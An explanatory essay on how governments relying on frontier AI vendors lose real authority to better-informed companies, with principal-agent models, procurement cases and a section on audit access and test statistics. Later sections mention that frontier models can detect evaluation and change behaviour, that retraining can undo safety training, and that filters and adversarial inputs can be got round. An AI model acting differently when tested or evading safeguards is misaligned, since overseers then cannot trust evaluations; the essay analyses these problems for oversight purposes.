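# Governments that depend on AI systems they cannot inspect: company knowledge and state authority

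## What do companies know, and what may governments decide?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems and know more than anyone else about how those systems behave, but they hold no public authority. Governments decide what the law allows, what the army may use and which system may handle a patient's records. They increasingly do this work with the same companies' products, which their officials often cannot inspect.

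GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Congress's auditor, reports that under federal guidance of April 2025 an agency should get authorisation from an appropriate official before it puts an AI system into operation. Suppose the system will summarise medical records at a veterans' hospital. The official can read the vendor's documentation, sit through a demonstration and try some questions. But she cannot find out what data went into the system, which internal tests it failed or what the company did about those failures unless the company chooses to show her. If her agency has no specialists to run trials, she has to rely on the vendor's account. She has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the company may hold much of the real authority, the effective control over the decision, because it has the information.

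Army Cyber Command makes a decision of this kind almost daily. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports the procedure as its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described it in October 2026. The command is building a workforce of AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to run, defend and attack networks, and for each task the staff decide whether to let the agent work alone or have a human check it. So far a human checks everything. Eubank's staff are better off than the hospital official, because they watch the agents work and retrain them where necessary. But they have seen the agents only on tasks they chose, and before they leave an agent alone they need to know how it will act on tasks nobody has yet given it.

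### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. A model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. In training, software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its next prediction. Later rounds of training reward the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. The resulting numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has a copy of them can run, study and change the model.

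Nobody can read an AI system's weights the way a programmer reads ordinary code. An administrator can trace the logic behind a strange database query result step by step, but when an AI system suggests that an agency deny someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that even the developers may not be clear about that reasoning.

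Deployment means putting the trained model to use. The weights usually stay on servers run by the developer (the company that trained the model) or a cloud company, and the customer sends in text and gets text back. Agency officials told GAO that they often buy AI this way, as a continuing service rather than a product they own. Under this arrangement, an agency can see only what goes into the model and what comes out. The agency may also buy from a contractor that has built the model into its own product, rather than from the developer, and the contractor may know little more about the model than the agency does.

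### Who holds what

| Holder | What it holds | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights | Run, study and alter the model |
| Developer | Training records | Trace a behaviour to the data or to a choice made in training |
| Developer | Internal test results | Learn of failures before customers meet them |
| Developer | Specialist staff | Interpret the tests and repair faults |
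| Government | Legal authority | Approve, buy, forbid or compel |
| Government | Classified threat information | Judge which attacks and misuses are likely |
| Government | Knowledge of how staff use the system | Judge what an error would cost |

Companies also lack knowledge that the government has. When the Pentagon announced its agreements with four developers in July 2025, it said that the partnerships would help the companies "understand and address critical national security needs", as quoted by MeriTalk, which implies that they did not yet understand those needs well. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), gave an example of what companies miss. His team cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15 with an agent that it built in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division.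 According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, he told defence companies to go to the people who do the work and learn their mission. Developers also cannot collect the government's own records for themselves. The Defense Logistics Agency alone handles roughly 13 billion transactions, and the Pentagon's central AI office draws on 800 data sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026).

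Some facts about AI systems are unknown to both companies and governments. As Kim (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, developers enlarge their models, see what abilities emerge and adjust, and they do not fully understand the result. A vendor's account can therefore be honest and still wrong. Full disclosure would only bring the government up to the company's level of knowledge.

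The items in the upper half of the table did not have to be in private hands. The internet began in 1969 as ARPANET, a Defense Department project. A defence research agency set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols and universities built the network. When private firms arrived in the 1990s, they built on a publicly designed system that officials understood. With large language models, Kim argues, the commercial promise was clear early, and a few technology firms already had the data, talent and computing power, so they went ahead with their own capital. Figures that GAO takes from Stanford University's AI Index support her argument. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, and corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024. Congress had recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the whole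 government. The two sums do not cover the same things or the same period, but the first is more than a hundred times the second, and the gap would remain large even after considerable adjustment.

Decades of outsourcing are an older cause. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, point out that in the Second World War US government planners dictated the terms on which industry made weapons, down to prices and wages. From the end of the 1970s, and faster in the following two decades, the government handed technology development to contractors and let its own ability to build, maintain and buy systems decline. Commercial money explains why no ministry trained a frontier model, but outsourcing better explains why so few people in government could check one. Brookings found that a little over 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised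 since 2016 mention AI skills. When GAO (2023) examined the Defense Department's AI workforce, the department could not fully identify who belonged to it.

### Customer, regulator, protector

Governments deal with AI companies in three roles, and much confusion comes from assuming that a power they hold in one role also applies in the others.

An agency that buys or rents a model is a customer, and its rights come from the contract. It can ask for test results, insist on conditions or buy from another supplier, and the company can decline its requests. The company also sets conditions through a usage policy, which says what customers may not do with the model. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over such terms in early 2026.

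A regulator can bind every company that makes or sells a product, including those that have no contract with the state, but only as far as the law empowers it. Kim offers genetically modified crops as a precedent. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety beforehand, without setting up rival biotechnology programmes. There is less agreement about who should do this work for frontier AI. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) analyses five American proposals. OpenAI's 2023 proposal left most of the tasks to the company's own teams, while a plan from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups gave them to Congress, federal agencies and independent auditors with full access to data.

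The state also protects systems that others run, such as power, water, payments and hospitals. It may have neither a contract with the AI developer nor clear information about what the operator is doing. A water company can adopt an AI product without any official knowing which model it contains, unless a law requires the company to report it. If the model fails, the public will still expect the government to deal with the consequences.

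Knowledge does not pass automatically between these roles. If the Pentagon obtains a test report under a contract that forbids sharing it, a hospital running the same model cannot use the report. The roles can also conflict. Three successive US administrations have made adopting AI in government a priority, and officials in a hurry to adopt a product have some reason not to press its maker too hard.

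### How much governments rely on these systems

In summer 2025, the Pentagon made four agreements, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the department would spend the full amounts only if it exercised all its options, and that OpenAI received its award in June, a month before the others.

Since then use has spread quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It passed a million users in two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and by September 2026 a senior official claimed more than 2 million in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). At the million-user mark the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, had recorded nearly 40 million prompts, or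 about 40 per user, as one would expect if many people had tried the tool but few had yet rebuilt their work around it. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, says that AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write the reports that Congress requires, which help legislators oversee the department (Fortune, 2026). The number of those reports had reached about 1,400 by 2020.

Civilian agencies report their uses of AI in an annual inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published the 2025 edition in April 2026, and it lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105 percent, from 1,757 the year before. Brookings put it at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100. On either count, part of the rise reflects fuller reporting. NASA went from 18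 listed uses to 425, and its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had begun to list research it had previously left out. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The entries that matter most for the official who signs the decisions are the 445 "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that affect people's rights, safety or certain other interests. Agencies must document testing, monitoring and appeals for these uses. Brookings found that some of the required information was missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. It also found that, among deployed uses for which agencies gave any details of development, 72 percent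 involved contractors.

Most of the inventory does not concern frontier models. It includes image recognition, anomaly detection and a good deal of ordinary statistics. Generative AI is growing fastest. At the 11 agencies examined in GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), it grew from 32 uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024, out of 1,110 AI uses of all kinds. But the inventory tracks this growth poorly, and it is least complete where staff are most likely to be using a frontier model. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. For many off-the-shelf commercial products, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have such uses without listing each one, unless the uses are high-impact. Yet more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees,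 an OMB official said in remarks reported by FedScoop.

None of these figures measures dependence. A government uses a system when its staff work with it, and depends on the system when leaving would be hard, because no substitute is ready or because data and routines are built around it. Two million people who draft memos with a chatbot may depend on it very little if another chatbot could replace it. By contrast, Toh and Mullins cite the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and targeting, as an example of dependence on much more than any one model. Taxpayers funded its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. It combines a vast store of sensor and other data with tools that include several companies' language models. Toh and Mullins also point to press reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems after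 the Pentagon had ordered it out. They are arguing for more public capacity, and nobody outside the Pentagon can measure how large the problem is, but difficulty in leaving is the right sign of dependence to look for.

The Pentagon has responded by using several suppliers. When ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil in August 2026, an official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department was building a system to prevent "AI vendor lock". This should work for drafting and summarising, since staff can switch to another model. The department becomes less dependent on any one company, but it still depends on a small group of companies, each of which keeps its own training records and test results and could leave. Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced the targeting platform, in 2018 after thousands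 of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract.

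## Why does power tend to move to whoever has the information?

Rulers depended on people who knew more than they did long before there were AI companies. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Economy and Society* (English edition 1968), compared a political master among trained officials to a "dilettante facing the expert". He thought this held whether the master was a king, a president, a parliament or the people voting in a referendum. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber also observed that a bureaucracy protects its advantage, preferring a poorly informed parliament and resisting parliament's attempts to find things out for itself.

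Only private businesses know more than the bureaucracy, and only in their own fields. A firm takes more care over facts than an official does because a miscalculation loses it money and may ruin it, while an official loses nothing by publishing a wrong statistic. A firm can also keep secrets more safely in its books than a government can in its files. With frontier AI, then, a minister knows far less than her officials, most of whom know far less than the developer.

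Weber thought that experts sometimes lose, and that being indispensable does not by itself give a group power. Slaves had no power even where the economy depended on their labour. A monarch could replace a troublesome official when others wanted the job, and many rulers made their experts argue in council so that no single adviser could steer them. The Pentagon's use of several AI suppliers resembles this method, but competition will discourage the companies from misleading it only if someone at the Pentagon can judge between their accounts.

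### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turns this kind of observation into an economic model that shows when the master loses control, and how much. The model was meant mainly for firms. A "principal" has the right to decide, and an "agent" looks for options and recommends one. (An agent in this sense is a person or firm that acts for another, not an AI agent.) Here, the principal is a government agency, the agent is an AI developer, and the options are different ways of setting up an AI system in a hospital: which version to use, on which records, and with how much human checking.

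At first all the options look alike to both sides. Each side knows that at least one option would be very bad for it, so neither wants to choose blindly. The state studies the options and has probability E of learning what each is worth. The company does the same, with probability e. The company then makes a recommendation and the state decides.

If the state has learned the facts, it picks its own best option, which is worth B. If only the company has learned them, it recommends the option it likes best, which is worth αB to the state on average. The number α measures how far the two sides' interests agree. At 1, the company's favourite is as good for the state as the state's own, and close to 0 it is almost worthless. But as long as α is above zero, accepting is better than doing nothing, which is worth zero, so an uninformed state accepts. The company then has real authority over the decision,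 although the state never gave up its formal authority. If neither side knows anything, the company admits it and nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the state can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, E is 0.1 and e is 0.9. The state makes its own choice 10 percent of the time and accepts the company's choice 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Its expected payoff is 10 + 48.6 = 58.6. The table compares this with some variations.

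| Situation | State's own choice | Company's choice | No action | State's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.1, e = 0.9, α = 0.6 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 58.6 |
| State studies more: E = 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 77 |
| Same, but company studies less: e = 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 68 |
| E = 0.1, e = 0.9, α = −0.5; state refuses what it cannot judge | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10 |
| Same, but state accepts by mistake | 10% | 81% | 9% | −30.5 |

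Given what she knows, the official in the top row is being sensible, not lazy or corrupt, when she approves the company's proposals. If she refused everything she could not judge for herself, her agency would get 10 instead of 58.6. So telling officials to be more sceptical achieves little unless somebody also gives them the means to find out more.

Raising E from 0.1 to 0.5 is worth 18.4 to the state, so it should spend no more than that on the extra knowledge. But the company may then put less effort into its own research, which benefits it only when the state does not overrule it, and the chance of that has dropped from 90 percent to 50 percent. If e falls to 0.6 as a result, about half the gain disappears. The company's effort would have to fall below about 0.29 before closer oversight left the state worse off than it was at the start.

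How much this effect matters depends on what the state is checking. Aghion and Tirole contrast their case with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax evasion, and more checking makes people behave better. An inspector who checks whether a developer left a failed test out of its report is doing ordinary monitoring. An agency that keeps replacing the developer's designs with its own is closer to their case, in which checking reduces initiative. Besides, a frontier developer studies its model largely for its commercial customers, so one agency's oversight is unlikely to change how much it does so by much.

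The less the two sides' interests agree, the more the state gains by learning more. The same rise in E would gain it 7.6 with α at 0.9 and 32.8 with α at 0.2. An agency with few specialists should therefore assign them to issues on which it and the company want different things. For example, both want the hospital's summaries to be accurate, but they may disagree about whether to publish the errors.

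Aghion and Tirole's basic model covers only positive values of α. A negative value means that the company's favourite option harms the state on average. A state that knows this refuses whatever it cannot judge, using its formal authority as a veto. It avoids the harm but gets almost nothing done, and raising E to 0.5 would now be worth 40. A state that wrongly believes its interests agree with the company's keeps accepting and loses 30.5. An official therefore needs to know roughly what α is to use the veto well, and the company may hold that information too.

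The veto also works only if doing nothing is harmless. Once an agency has built its work around a system, it no longer is. If switching the system off would do the agency 70 units of harm, it will accept a proposal that does 50. The dependence described in the previous section therefore weakens the state even when it knows that the proposal is bad.

### How officials lose control without giving it up

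Real authority can move to the company without any change in the rules, often because officials are overloaded. An official who has to approve twenty AI systems cannot study each one as closely as she could study a single system. Aghion and Tirole argue that a well-run firm will deliberately accept some overload, because subordinates have more reason to take initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. This is a fair argument against trying to inspect everything, but it assumes that the projects subordinates favour do the firm some good.

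Urgency also shifts power toward whoever has the information. Aghion and Tirole calculate that the sooner a product will be obsolete, the less time a principal should spend investigating it, and that she should approve it at once if she trusts the agent enough. Frontier models may have successors within months, so a six-month evaluation can finish after the model is no longer sold.

The number of principals who share the benefit of checking also matters. If ten agencies rent the same model, each would pay the whole cost of studying it and get a tenth of the benefit, so each has some reason to leave it to the others. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, this free riding usually means that several principals together learn less than one would alone. The exception is when knowledge becomes very hard to acquire beyond a certain depth, because ten shallow investigations may then uncover more than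 a single one. When the principals want different things, an agent may also play them off against each other.

The company also chooses how much to tell the state. Suppose it has background knowledge that would help the state study the question itself. Let β be the share of its best possible benefit that the company still gets when the state picks the option the state prefers. If the state stays ignorant, the company gets its own preferred option whenever it is informed, which happens with probability e. If the state learns the facts, the company gets β. The company therefore gains by sharing only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9, it would have to keep more than 90 percent of its benefit after being overruled, which is a demanding condition. The best-informed companies thus have the strongest reason to withhold what they know, unless their interests are very close to the state's.

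An agent who holds the decision himself risks nothing by informing someone who can only advise him. A government agency that cannot forbid what a company does might therefore learn more from the company than an agency that can. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this result would hold once the agent cares about money, because he might then hide how well the two sides' interests agree to get a better price. Their doubt applies to AI companies, which do care about money.

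### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

Jensen and Meckling's *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992) gives a simple way to sort the remedies. Decisions go better when the person making them has the relevant knowledge, so a remedy can either move the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or move that right to whoever has the knowledge.

How easily knowledge can be passed on depends on the kind of knowledge. A price is easy to communicate, but scientific knowledge is hard to pass on, however widely it applies, because the recipient has to understand it well enough to act on it. As Jensen and Meckling remark, nobody acquires physics by buying a physics book. Similarly, a developer that sends a hospital 300 pages of test results has passed on very little knowledge if the hospital employs nobody who can interpret them.

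After a failure, people can often identify a single fact that the company could have sent the agency in one email, but nobody knew beforehand that this fact would matter. To be sure of including it, the company would have had to send everything it knew, and the agency would have had to read it all.

Letting the company decide avoids that expense but also lets it follow its own interests. Jensen and Meckling describe this trade-off inside a firm. As a decision moves down from the chief executive towards the people with detailed knowledge, the firm loses less through ignorance and more through conflicting aims. The decision is best made at the level where moving it further down would increase the losses from conflicting aims by as much as it would reduce the losses from ignorance. Even there, the firm will make some bad decisions for both reasons.

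A government can divide decisions about an AI system between itself and the developer. It might let the developer choose the training method but decide for itself whether the system may recommend denying someone a benefit. Jensen and Meckling also separate the right to propose and carry out an action from the right to approve and monitor it. In much government buying of AI, the company already proposes and the official approves. But approval also requires knowledge, so dividing the rights without moving any knowledge leaves the official with authority but not the knowledge to use it well, as in the top row of the table.

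Markets give owners a financial reason to make good decisions that public officials lack. An owner who misuses a machine gets less for it when he sells it, but an official cannot sell her right to approve medical software, and her salary will not reflect the value of her approval. Organisations try to compensate with measurements, rewards and rules, but these have faults too. Jensen and Meckling point out that a manager judged on cost will reduce quality unless his superiors can easily observe it.

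### What the parties leave out of the contract

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. They start from the premise that nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance. Power therefore lies with whoever has the right to decide what the contract leaves open, which is normally the owner of the facility.

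In their model, the person who runs the service can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, though the cost cuts also lower quality somewhat. A private owner can cut costs without asking. He keeps the savings while the government suffers the loss of quality, so he cuts too much. He must bargain with the government to be paid for an improvement, and the government takes half the gain, so he improves less than he should. A public employee needs permission for both and can be replaced once his ideas are known, so he has little reason to attempt either. Contracting out is better when cost cutting does little harm or when improvements matter a great deal. Public provision is better when the harm nearly cancels the savings and improvements would add little, or when public employees have nearly as strong a reason to make them.

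One of their cases is a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which the firm ESMOR ran for the US immigration service. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR had to hire, but the firm managed, within those terms, to employ guards who had only guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials on site, and some months before the riot it had encouraged the service to reassign an officer who complained. The service could have enforced the contract more firmly, but that would have been easier if its own officials had been allowed to know what was going on.

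Hart and colleagues think private firms should make weapons, because innovation matters enormously and a government can require a weapon to meet exact performance standards. They reach the opposite conclusion about foreign policy and the armed forces, where the government's needs change unpredictably and a private owner could demand a huge payment in an emergency. A frontier model resembles both cases. Innovation matters as much as it does with weapons, and private firms have supplied much of it. But an agency can specify a missile's range much more easily than it can specify how a general-purpose model should answer every question its staff may ask.

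Suppose a developer moves a hospital to a version of its model that costs less to run but does slightly worse on rare diseases. If the contract promises access to a summarising service without fixing the version or the error rate, the developer may not have breached it. Competition helps where customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues expect it to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. Doctors who use the summarising tool face much the same problem, because they can see that a summary reads well but will not notice a missing allergy unless they check the record.

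Hart and colleagues assume that both parties can see the quality but have difficulty proving it to a court. So an agency that had all the company's knowledge could still lose control through a badly drafted contract. With frontier AI, the agency usually lacks that knowledge and has a poor contract as well, and gaining the knowledge will not by itself give it the right to refuse a new version.

### Why medicines are different

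States regulate medicines they did not invent. When a drug company applies for approval, it knows far more about its compound than the regulator does. The regulator still has real power to decide, so having more information does not always bring more power.

The explanation is that a company generally may not sell a new medicine until it has shown, usually through trials on patients, that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. Aghion and Tirole allow for this possibility. They distinguish "hard" information, which the recipient can verify, from "soft" information, which the recipient has to take on trust. When the information is hard and one of the options would do harm, an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has shown that his proposal is not the harmful one. She needs the power to refuse and the ability to check his evidence, but she does not have to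 discover anything herself.

The regulator also does not need to know exactly how the medicine works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without a settled explanation of how they worked. A well-designed trial compares patients who take the drug with those who do not, and that can be enough. So being unable to read a model's weights like ordinary code does not by itself prevent governments from regulating frontier AI. Aviation and banking supervisors also control firms that know more than they do.

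There is some evidence that the method works for simple AI. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, including the regulation of medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, three quarters of them in radiology, but none that used generative AI. Most do one narrow task, and FDA reviewers can still assess them. Rost rates the FDA's accountability arrangements as strong because the agency reviews evidence before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order a device off the market.

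Rost rates the voluntary promises of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design of his six cases. But the FDA has decades of law and experience behind it, while the companies chose to make their promises voluntary. Rost acknowledges that his cases cannot separate the effect of more capable technology from the effect of weaker institutions, and the ratings are his alone. Some of the apparent problem with frontier AI may therefore come from the lack of a law like the one governing drugs, rather than from the technology.

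The way medicines are regulated only partly suits AI. Every tablet is meant to be the same as those in the trial, and a medicine is sold for stated conditions, but a developer can change an AI model after it is tested, and customers will use it in ways that nobody tested. The FDA has begun to approve plans for changes to medical devices in advance, which is easier when a device has one purpose.

### When the company does not know either

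Developers do not fully understand their own models, so a company may lack the knowledge that gives it an advantage in the theory so far. Aghion and Tirole assume that an uninformed agent will admit his ignorance and recommend doing nothing. A company with a product to sell may be unwilling to do that, or may not realise how little it knows.

A variation on the top row of the table shows how much the state could lose this way. Suppose the company always recommends something, the state loses 100 on average from a blind recommendation, and the state mistakes it for an informed one. With e at 0.9, the state's payoff falls from 58.6 to 49.6, which is tolerable. With e at 0.5, it falls to −8, and the state would have done better to buy nothing. Disclosure cannot help in that case until someone has produced the knowledge.

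The AI system may also make that knowledge harder to produce. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a fairly simple statistical tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Outsiders cannot check COMPAS because its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so a court order to disclose the method would largely solve the problem. But recent frontier models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and Rost argues that even full access to weights and training logs would not be enough to check them. He takes the finding that models do this from earlier research and does not test it or measure how often it happens, so it is a reason to treat test results with caution but does not prove them worthless.

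If he is right, a good test result is softer information than it appears, because an AI system, unlike a tablet, may act differently when it is being tested. A developer could hand over every result honestly, a competent official could check every figure, and both could still be wrong about how the system will behave on the ward. The company's power could not then come from knowing more than the official. The outcome would depend on the rule for cases in which nobody knows. The company would have to wait under a law like the one for medicines, but in an ordinary purchase with a deadline, the official would probably sign.

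## What would it take to inspect a frontier model?

Inspecting a system means gathering evidence about it oneself instead of relying on what its maker says. The official at the veterans' hospital would face three obstacles if she tried, which Jenna Burrell distinguished in a 2016 analysis of opaque algorithms that Rost summarises. The company may keep the facts secret, the official may lack the training to understand them, and a large machine-learning system may be too complicated for anyone to follow, including the people who built it.

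A law or a contract can overcome secrecy, and an agency can hire experts, though that takes longer. Only research can reduce the third obstacle. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a simpler case, a program called FST for analysing DNA evidence. After a US federal court ordered the release of its source code, an audit found that the program left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA. The published description of the method did not reveal this choice, which made guilt look likelier than it was. Secrecy was the main obstacle in that case, and experts could find the fault by reading the code once it was released, but nobody can find a fault in a frontier model by reading its weights.

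### What an outsider lacks

Cen and colleagues studied lawsuits over AI and other automated systems, in which one side controls the system and the other has to prove that the system caused harm. They list seven sources of asymmetry between the two sides. Four are things a company could hand over: the model, the data behind it, documents that record design decisions, and logs of how the system behaved after release. An outsider can make little use of these without the other three, which are expertise, compute (processing power) and infrastructure, meaning the software tools developers use to run and analyse their models.

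When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, it wanted to know which of its articles the company had used for training. OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which the newspaper's side could search the training data. The *Times* said it had spent more than 150 hours on the work when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. It blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the plaintiffs had handled the machine. The newspaper then argued that OpenAI was in the best position to do the search. The *Times* had access to the data, but OpenAI had the tools and knew how to use them.

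Outsiders may also have to justify their requests with evidence that only access would give them. TrueAllele is another DNA program, and Cen and colleagues found that courts refused to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where it was disputed. A government can avoid this problem more easily than a defendant can. A statute can require the same documents from every supplier, so that an official does not have to show why she needs them, although she still has to know which documents to ask for.

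One kind of access can partly replace another. To find out how often the hospital's system leaves allergies out of its summaries, the official can run a few thousand records through it, or compare logs of past summaries with the records behind them. She needs expertise and some computing power, but the company can keep the weights, its most sensitive material, to itself. Such substitutes work less well for checking whether a model has a dangerous ability that no user has yet brought out, because the logs will contain no trace of it.

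### What each level of access reveals

Researchers sort access to a model into levels, and the table lists the usual ones. Documents have a separate row because they can accompany any level of access.

| Access | What an inspector can do | What remains hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs, count failures, try to provoke bad answers | Why a failure happened, and which abilities the chosen inputs did not bring out |
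| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | See how likely the model was to choose each word, and some of its internal activity | Which parts of the model produce a behaviour |
| White-box | Examine and alter internal computations, retrain the model, search for failures automatically | Which data or decisions in training led to a behaviour |
| Documents about training and use | Trace faults to data and decisions, aim tests at gaps in the company's own | How the finished model handles a new input |

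The argument that black-box access is insufficient goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). At that time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mainly with black-box access. Auditors with only this access can try just a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. They also cannot examine the parts of the system separately. If a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, anyone who gets round the filter can still use the model's dangerous ability. Asking the model to explain itself does not settle the matter, because language models' explanations of their answers often do not match how they reached them.

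Companies can make black-box tests more informative without revealing a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting evaluators switch off the filters, read the model's intermediate reasoning, and use a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators can then tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it.

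Partial internal access reduces the number of queries an inspector needs. Suppose the official submits a record that mentions a penicillin allergy, and the model includes it in the summary. A model chooses each word partly by chance, so the next run might leave the allergy out. With black-box access, she would have to repeat the query many times to find out how often that happens. If she can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, she may learn from a few runs whether it was nearly certain to mention the allergy or only slightly more likely than not. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports intermittent failures in a small Google model. Even with the randomness setting at zero, about 5.5 percent of the answers in the first set of trials were failures. If a prompt fails one time in 20, a single test will miss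 the problem 95 percent of the time.

With white-box access, a computer can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, using the same mathematics that adjusts the weights in training. This often finds strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. An inspector can also retrain the model. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid this work. An inspector can retrain the model in the same way to learn what someone who stole it could do with it.

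Documents help an inspector decide what to test. If she knows that the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, she can test how it treats patients from other countries. If she can see the company's internal results, she can spend her time on what the company left out.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit, because it yields evidence about how the actual system behaves, whatever its design, and carries less risk of leaks than deeper access does. The two papers do not really contradict each other. Black-box tests are the natural way to measure an ordinary error such as a missing allergy. Inspectors need deeper access mostly for failures that are rare or that somebody has tried to suppress.

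How much an inspector learns also depends on how long she has. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, although the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 working days in most cases. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can seldom design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The same paper proposes matching access to the size of the change. Evaluators would get black-box access and a little information for a minor update, and partial internal access for a large improvement. They would get white-box access and full documents when a model's abilities improve exceptionally or the decision to release it depends on the evaluation.

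### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be after a clean run, statisticians look for the value at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of that length with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

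| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 24,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1,250 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The last column multiplies the bound by the number of uses, a method that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends as a first approximation. The true number of failures may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. Ten people spending a minute on each answer can check 24,000 answers in a 40-hour week, while checking 300,000 would take 5,000 hours of work. The Pentagon's portal recorded nearly 40 million prompts in about its first two months, so even after 300,000 clean tests, the bound would have allowed about 400 failures in that time. How much those failures matter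 would depend on their severity, which could range from clumsy sentences to wrong coordinates.

None of this is new or unique to AI. As *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that demonstrating a very small probability of failure takes a great many trials.

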